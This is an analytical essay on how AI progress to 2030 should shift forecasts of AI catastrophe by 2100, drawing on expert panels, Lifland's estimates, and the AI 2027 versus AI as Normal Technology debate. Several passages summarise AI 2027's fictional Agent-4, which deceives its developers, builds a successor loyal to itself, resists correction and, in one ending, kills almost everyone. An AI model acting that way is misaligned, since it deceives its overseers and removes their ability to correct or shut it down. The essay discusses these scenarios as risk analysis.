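Forecasters revise their forecasts only to the extent that news differs from what they expected. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. That progress was still faster than LEAP's median expert had expected.

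Suppose a test result is twice as likely if powerful AI is close as if it is far off. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance that powerful AI was close would move to about 95% after seeing the result. Someone at 50% would move to 67%, and someone at 10% to 18%. All three treat the evidence the same way, but the person who started at 50% moves most.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, changed his forecasts only slightly after METR's report because he had expected something like it. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described this acceleration in public, so anyone who changed their forecasts a lot in November had probably made a mistake earlier. That seems too harsh, because AI companies have an interest in making their progress look impressive, and confirmation from outside researchers is new evidence even if the companies had already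 made the claim. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, so he is now more cautious than the group that changed its forecasts more.

One can also doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. He reports that, inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend. Someone who agrees with him would expect high benchmark scores almost as much if powerful AI were decades away as if it were imminent, so those scores should barely change their forecast.

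Naam's objection also applies to METR's report on Anthropic, since METR measured the pace of progress by scores on well-specified tests. However, he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less detail about its internal use of AI than OpenAI has. Progress at Anthropic could have accelerated while the work he describes at OpenAI did not.

A third reason to leave a long-run forecast unchanged is that AGI may also depend on something that takes longer. Suppose AGI requires both automated coding, expected in 2032, and reliable handling of long and poorly defined office work, expected in 2050. If the two develop separately, changing the expected date for automated coding to 2028 leaves the date for AGI at 2050. If automated coders would speed up work on the other problem, AGI could arrive decades earlier. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation,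 so one problem that takes longer to solve is enough to delay it.

In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, Kokotajlo and Lifland shared a model and most of their evidence, but they disagreed much more about the late dates than the early ones. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027. Kokotajlo reached 90% in April 2030, but Lifland didn't reach it until October 2070. Faster progress can bring the early part of a forecast forward while leaving a long tail to allow for obstacles that nobody has met yet.

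They also based their August dates on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who came to expect a long government-imposed pause could move an ordinary AGI forecast later but leave one based on this assumption unchanged.

### Catastrophe by 2100

No one appears to have published repeated forecasts from a constant panel on an identically worded question about an AI catastrophe by 2100. The nearest substitute is to compare superforecasters in the XPT in 2022 with those on the LEAP panel in 2026. Both projects define a catastrophe the same way, but the groups and the exact questions differ.

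| Superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| By 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| By 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% |

The estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, though from a level so low that rounding could explain much of the change. The estimate for 2100 rose by only about an eighth. Superforecasters' median date for advanced AI moved from 2060 to 2047, under different definitions. If the risk accumulated at a steady rate after that date, advanced AI arriving 13 years sooner would raise the 2100 estimate from 2.13% to about 2.8%. Superforecasters seem to expect advanced AI sooner without seeing it as more dangerous once it exists, although differences between the groups could easily hide an increase of that size.

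The LEAP experts' answers imply that benchmark surprises should have only a modest effect on their forecasts for 2100. Their median risk estimate is 5% overall and 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid. If they give rapid progress a 20% chance, the risk in all other cases must average 3.75%. If surprising benchmark results then raised the chance of rapid progress to 30%, the overall risk would rise only to about 5.6%.

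That calculation works differently for people who expect the decisive events very soon. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people within six months, or that someone or something will overthrow the government. For anyone who thinks AI could take control in 2027, evidence about 2027 is most of the available evidence about 2100. Mother Jones describes the most immediate of these warnings as outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

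## Two opposed accounts of what the years to 2030 settle

Evidence about 2027 is more useful for forecasting 2100 if an event that is very hard to undo could happen soon. Two works from April 2025 present opposing views on whether one could. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a committee vote in October 2027 that decides whether humanity survives. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change society over decades while people and institutions shape the results.

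### The vote in AI 2027

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. By autumn 2027 its best system, Agent-4, makes years of progress in weeks, and some of the company's researchers suspect it has aims of its own. A whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

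In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of the company. By the end of 2027 people have probably lost their last chance of staying in control, though hardly anyone notices. By the end of 2029 most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and the world is unusually stable. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everybody.

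Someone living in that world in January 2030 would have good reason to forecast a prosperous century. Forecasters who had predicted growth and peace would have excellent records, while those who had predicted disaster would be mocked. So if AI goes wrong in the way this scenario describes, the most easily measured outcomes in 2030 could mislead people about the rest of the century.

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Its replacement is easier to monitor but makes AI research only about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The US government sells OpenBrain most of the computing power of the company's American competitors, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power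 from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence (AI vastly better than the best humans in every field) still arrives in April 2028.

A small group of humans keeps control in this ending. A committee of 10 to 20 executives and officials has to approve any change to the rules the AI follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending second, to show a more hopeful outcome, and they say it is not a recommendation.

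The two endings differ because two committee members vote differently. If history were that sensitive to a couple of votes, the next few years would matter a great deal but would still not help much in forecasting 2100 from 2026. A forecaster could predict every AI capability of 2027 correctly and still not know how the committee would vote.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can have large effects. They divide the route from research to social change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new laws or new ways of organising work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance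 in AI methods need not cause sudden change in the other stages.

One limit is safety. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. Another limit is the time reorganisation takes. Electricity had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Learning from the real world is also slow. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars needed over two decades, because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe enough to allow the next.

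Narayanan and Kapoor think that the benefits and risks of AI come more from deploying it than from developing it. If so, people have many chances to influence the outcome after a new capability appears. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), they extend this to AI that improves its own design, because they think the main limits on its power would be external.

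When the *AI 2027* team asks them what 2027 will look like, they answer that it will be much like 2025. They decline to give scenarios for 2035 or 2045, arguing that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They also attach no probabilities to their predictions.

This restraint limits what we can conclude from their account about 2100. The account gives reasons to doubt that the next few years will settle the century, but it doesn't predict that the century will be safe. A reader could accept all of it and still think the risk in the 2080s is high.

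"AI as Normal Technology" makes some predictions that we can check, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. AI models' success in the Metaculus Cup can't refute a claim about teams with such tools, but the prediction no longer looks safe.

### What the two sides agree on

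In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed, but couldn't find any. Four months later, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points of agreement. Its authors include Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* side.

Much of the agreement depends on distinguishing today's AI from "strong AGI", which could do virtually everything top humans do, including learning new tasks and working independently, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides broadly think AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agree that the world would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

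| Subject | Shared view in 2025 | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI could match or beat experts on nearly all existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores don't mean that AI can do the job |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
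| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not soon, and only through long contact with the real world |
| Automated AI research | Dangerous if it causes rapid progress in secret | Likely to cause very rapid progress | Likely to run into other bottlenecks |
| Alignment | Unsolved, so treat every system as possibly misaligned | Essential for strong AGI, because other controls will fail | Helpful, alongside other means of control |

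Both sides also agree on a good deal of policy. They think nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They want governments to build up their own technical expertise, and developers to accept independent audits and protect whistleblowers. They also think it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy, partly because people learn about AI's weaknesses by using it.

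The two sides' short-range forecasts may now overlap less than they did in 2025. By November 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. That is a narrower achievement than strong AGI, but they expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have moved in the same direction, the next two years should provide more evidence about which side's forecasts are better.

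### How similar short forecasts fit opposed long ones

Accelerating growth can look almost the same as steady growth at first. Suppose two people both expect AI to become twice as useful over the next two years. One thinks every later doubling will also take two years, and the other thinks each doubling will take 20% less time than the one before. After four years, the first expects AI to be 4 times as useful as at the start and the second expects about 5 times. After nine years, the first expects about 23 times and the second nearly 1,300 times.

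The two camps could also agree about AI's abilities throughout and still disagree about the results. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. Their case for slow change depends on what happens after a capability exists, so benchmark results do little to test it, and measures of how people use AI do more. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

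Kokotajlo's own record supports the distinction between technical and social forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* "eerily accurate" but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. One forecaster is a small sample, but if he turns out to be right about AI in 2030, we might be tempted to trust his view of 2100 too.

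The arrival of strong AGI by the end of 2030 could still be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view. His median date in late 2025 was 2030, so he gave it roughly a 50% chance by then. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure, but suppose their view implies 2%. Someone who started out trusting both sides equally should put 96% of their trust in Kokotajlo if strong AGI arrives by then, but only 66% in Narayanan and Kapoor if it doesn't. Its absence would be even weaker evidence against Lifland, whose median was 2035.

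Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if their account is wrong, it will be wrong as a whole, and they think this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They also argue that it is hard to find a consistent position between the two accounts, because each combines its own view of how technology affects society with its own way of reading evidence. An average of the two forecasts for 2040 might therefore describe a world that neither side thinks is possible.

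### Less time for institutions to adapt

The most common reason for concern among LEAP's panelists was the loss of time to adapt. Suppose a regulator needs three years to study a new kind of AI and write rules for it. If the technology changes fundamentally every six years, suitable rules are in force half the time, but if it changes every two years, the rules are always out of date. Meanwhile, people come to depend on systems that nobody has checked properly. In *AI 2027*, senior officials who use the most advanced AI would find losing it as disabling as working without a laptop.

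Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that if AI cannot fully automate AI research until the end of 2035, AI at the current level or higher will have had a decade to spread through the economy first. Governments and companies would then have ten years of experience with weaker systems before they faced the most dangerous ones.

The normal-technology reply is that they will get that experience anyway, because diffusion is slow even when research is fast. Some of it will come from accidents. New curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, followed the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded with automated testing, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported weaknesses. A forecaster who projected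 those early attacks forward would have overestimated the long-run damage.

However, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can do harm without waiting for diffusion, because they do not need the slow organisational changes that a business does. Their answer to misuse is resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Measures to build it could include screening orders for synthetic DNA, or using AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of schools and hospitals before criminals do.

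Resilience requires governments to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done little. They had yet to see concrete action from the US federal government even on measures that both sides support, such as audits and protection for safety researchers. That weakens the argument that warnings bring safeguards, because policymakers have had warnings about AI for years, and people who agree about little else have recommended the same first steps.

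*AI 2027* also describes a danger that could arise before AI diffuses widely and without effective warning. OpenBrain uses Agent-4 internally, so the crucial events happen before most businesses can adopt it. No smaller AI takeover comes first for people to learn from, and they take later warnings less seriously because they remember predictions of AI-enabled bioweapons and market crashes that never came true. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* criticizes the normal-technology account partly on this ground, disputing the idea that we shouldn't prepare for risks until they are close.

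### A single transition and the power of whoever leads it

With most technologies, people make mistakes and correct them. They may no longer be able to do so once an AI system is better than its overseers at research and persuasion, because a system with the wrong aims could prevent the correction. People would then hand over control only once, as in the transition model, and the care they took beforehand would matter for as long as the system lasted.

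Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect one such step. They think people control AI through thousands of separate decisions about where to use it and what to let it do, most of which can be reversed. They also think people can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't look especially hard. *AI 2027* agrees about weaker systems but expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Experience up to 2030 may not settle this disagreement, since both sides expect people to succeed in controlling weaker systems.

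Being first could also matter for a long time. Agent-4 speeds up AI research about 70 times, so a company that worked at that speed for two months while its competitor worked at the ordinary rate would make almost twelve years' worth of progress. In the slowdown ending, some members of OpenBrain's leadership fantasise about using such a lead to take over the world, perhaps by secretly training the AI systems to be loyal to them. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them and partly because the safety team could now detect the hidden loyalty.

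Kapoor and Narayanan draw nearly the opposite conclusion from a gap of a few months. They point out that the methods for building AI are well known, that other countries can match the leading systems within months, and that anyone can download models only slightly behind the best. If AI research continues at roughly its ordinary speed, a two-month lead means only that rivals reach the same capabilities two months later. So the size of the lead in 2030 is less informative than how much AI speeds up research, which is much harder for outsiders to observe.

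Kokotajlo's group proposed slowing down because of the danger of a race. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the group's *AI 2040: Plan A* imagines the US and China agreeing to ban runaway AI progress, with checks on both sides. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment and on distributing power widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would spread development over perhaps ten years instead of one. Change would still be very fast by normal standards, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

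The objection is that delay may only postpone the danger, or make it worse. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on access to powerful models would delay the danger by only a few months unless governments made the restrictions extremely intrusive. AI has no scarce physical ingredient, like enriched uranium, that inspectors can track. If a government relied on restrictions and a single discovery then made powerful models cheap to train, the danger would arrive suddenly in a society that hadn't prepared.

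This argument works better against delay alone than against *Plan A*, which would use the time to prepare. But preparation makes the result depend on what people do throughout the 2030s, so we could infer only a limited amount about risk in 2100 from an agreement signed in 2028. We would also need to know whether the agreement held and what researchers learned while it did.

### Lock-in and effects that fade

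Many institutions that seemed permanent have changed or ended because their founders died, successors reinterpreted the rules, or rivals overthrew them. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove these causes of change. Computers can preserve a detailed record of an institution's aims without accumulating errors. AI systems could then pursue those aims indefinitely, with copies of the same system taking the place of successors who might think differently. If the institution also had overwhelming economic and military power, no outsider could remove it. They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years or longer.

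Their argument shows that extreme lock-in may be possible, but not that anybody will want it or that AGI will come soon. It assumes that the institution's founders can give an AI system the aims they intend and keep their monopoly on force, both of which would be difficult. William MacAskill's 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers a wider range of ways events this century could have lasting effects, including the founding of AGI-based institutions and the settlement of space.

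The committee in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending shows how lock-in might begin. Its members disagree about whether the AI should balance the interests of all humans or only of Americans, and about whether they need safeguards against their own power. They mostly avoid these questions because they have more urgent work. Temporary rules written in a hurry by 10 or 20 people could become permanent just because superintelligence arrives before anybody revises them.

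Lock-in could affect people's lives even if nobody dies. The Forethought essay distinguishes between preventing an AI takeover and improving the future if no takeover happens. Two worlds could both avoid catastrophe until 2100, one with free elections and the other under a dictatorship that nobody can remove, and forecasts of mass deaths would not distinguish between them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about lasting effects, but from government controls. They note that bombings after the invention of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance powers, and they fear that emergency restrictions on AI would grow into permanent control over what people may build and publish. But court rulings and executive action eventually reversed US restrictions on encryption software. So only some early decisions about a technology last for generations, and it would have been hard to predict which.

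The philosopher Christian Tarsney gives a way to put numbers on this in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He supposes that every year there is some chance of an unrelated event that cancels the effect of an earlier action. For instance, a country might avoid a dictatorship in 2030 and fall to a different one in 2060. If the chance is r per year, the expected share of the effect that remains after t years is

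$$(1-r)^t$$

If an effect that begins in 2030 fades by 1% a year, 49% of it remains in 2100. At 5% a year, only 3% remains. True lock-in means that the annual rate of fading, r, is close to zero. At 0.1%, for example, 93% would remain.

We don't know how fast the influence of 2030 fades, and that uncertainty raises the share we should expect to remain in 2100. Suppose annual rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely. After 70 years, 49% would remain at the slower rate and 3% at the faster one, so the expected share is 26%. Using the average rate of 3% would give only 12%. Almost all of the expected share comes from the slower rate, so even a modest chance of lock-in can account for most of what we should expect 2030 to contribute to 2100.

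In LEAP's medians, the yearly risk after rapid progress is about 4.5 times the yearly risk after slow progress in 2031–2050 and about 5.3 times in the following fifty years, so the relative difference shows no sign of fading. If the extra risk faded at 5% a year, measured from the middle of each period, the second ratio would be about 1.6. At 1% a year, it would be about 3.5. Either the panelists expect the effects of rapid progress to last almost undiminished, or much of the ratio comes from what rapid progress reveals about the world. The second explanation seems more plausible to me, because evidence doesn't fade as effects do. For example, if slow progress is a sign that AGI is a century away, it is equally relevant to the risk in 2040 and in 2090.

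### Risk by the date AGI arrives

Before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland asked users of two internet forums how the risk from AI depends on when AGI arrives. His own estimates of the risk, in *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), change little with the arrival date. The last column of the table multiplies his two figures to give each period's contribution to the total risk of existential catastrophe.

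| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk if it does | Contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.7 |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5 |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1 |

The contributions add up to about 50%, and only about a tenth of that total comes from AGI arriving before 2030. The estimates are now four years old, and Lifland has since come to expect powerful AI much sooner, but that alone needn't have changed his total much. If he became certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030 and kept the same conditional estimates, the total would rise from 50% to 60%.

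The estimates are flat because time helps in only some of the ways he thinks humanity could succeed. He gave a 10% chance that alignment turns out to be fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He gave a 20% chance that people solve it mostly through hard technical work. More years would probably help with that, though some of them might pass before there are strong systems to study. The remaining 20% was for technical work combined with a lot of government help and cooperation between developers. He wasn't sure whether delay would help or hurt in that case, since the developers leading later might care less about safety.

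Lifland's answers vary less with AGI's arrival date than most in the thread. About forty people answered the same questions in a poll, and their median answer falls from about 87% if AGI arrives before 2025 to about 34% if it arrives after 2060, a ratio of roughly 2.6. They were volunteers on forums where many people worry about AI, so the absolute percentages are a poor guide to expert opinion.

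In the thread's LessWrong copy, one commenter explains why AGI might still be dangerous if it arrives late. The commenter expected AGI soon, so they thought a world where it arrives in 2042 would probably be a strange one. For example, a frightening accident in 2025 might lead to a ban that lasts 15 years, until North Korea builds AGI anyway. By then the necessary computing power would be cheaper, and progress after the breakthrough could be faster. The commenter would have given a lower overall risk if they had shared other forecasters' longer timelines, because AGI in 2042 would then mostly mean ordinary, gradual progress. So two people who answer a question about "late AGI" may be imagining different histories.

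Lifland's risk of catastrophe is only 1.4 times as high for the earliest arrival as for the latest, while the LEAP panel's is five times as high after rapid progress as after slow. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a risk that starts at 45% can't triple. Odds, which divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't, avoid this limit, but a large difference remains. Lifland's odds of catastrophe are 2.3 times as high for the earliest arrival, and the panel's are 5.4 times as high after rapid progress.

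The main reason is that the two questions set different conditions. The answers in the thread all assume that AGI arrives and set no deadline for the catastrophe. LEAP told its experts only how far AI had progressed by 2030 and asked them to forecast the risk by 2100. If progress to 2030 is slow, AGI might not arrive by 2100, or might arrive in, say, 2095, leaving only five years for a catastrophe. These possibilities lower the panel's risk estimate for slow progress without making AGI itself any safer.

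The panel's risk estimate is five times higher after rapid progress (10%) than after slow progress (2%), and some of that gap could reflect the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2100. If AGI is certain to arrive by then after rapid progress, the risk given AGI is 10%. Lifland's estimate for AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030 is 1.33 times the estimate for AGI arriving after 2060, which would make the risk from late AGI 7.5%. To get the panel's 2% after slow progress, the chance that AGI arrives by 2100 would have to be as low as 27%.

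That is hard to reconcile with the 80% chance of AGI before 2100 that the median LEAP expert gave in another survey. Even if AGI were certain after moderate or rapid progress, the overall chance would reach 80% only if slow progress had a probability of about 27% or less. The economists surveyed by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues gave slow progress a 39% chance. This calculation is rough because it combines medians and averages from different questions, but it suggests that the panel's experts also think AGI would be considerably safer if it came late, or that many of them expect it to come too close to 2100 for its worst harms to occur by then.
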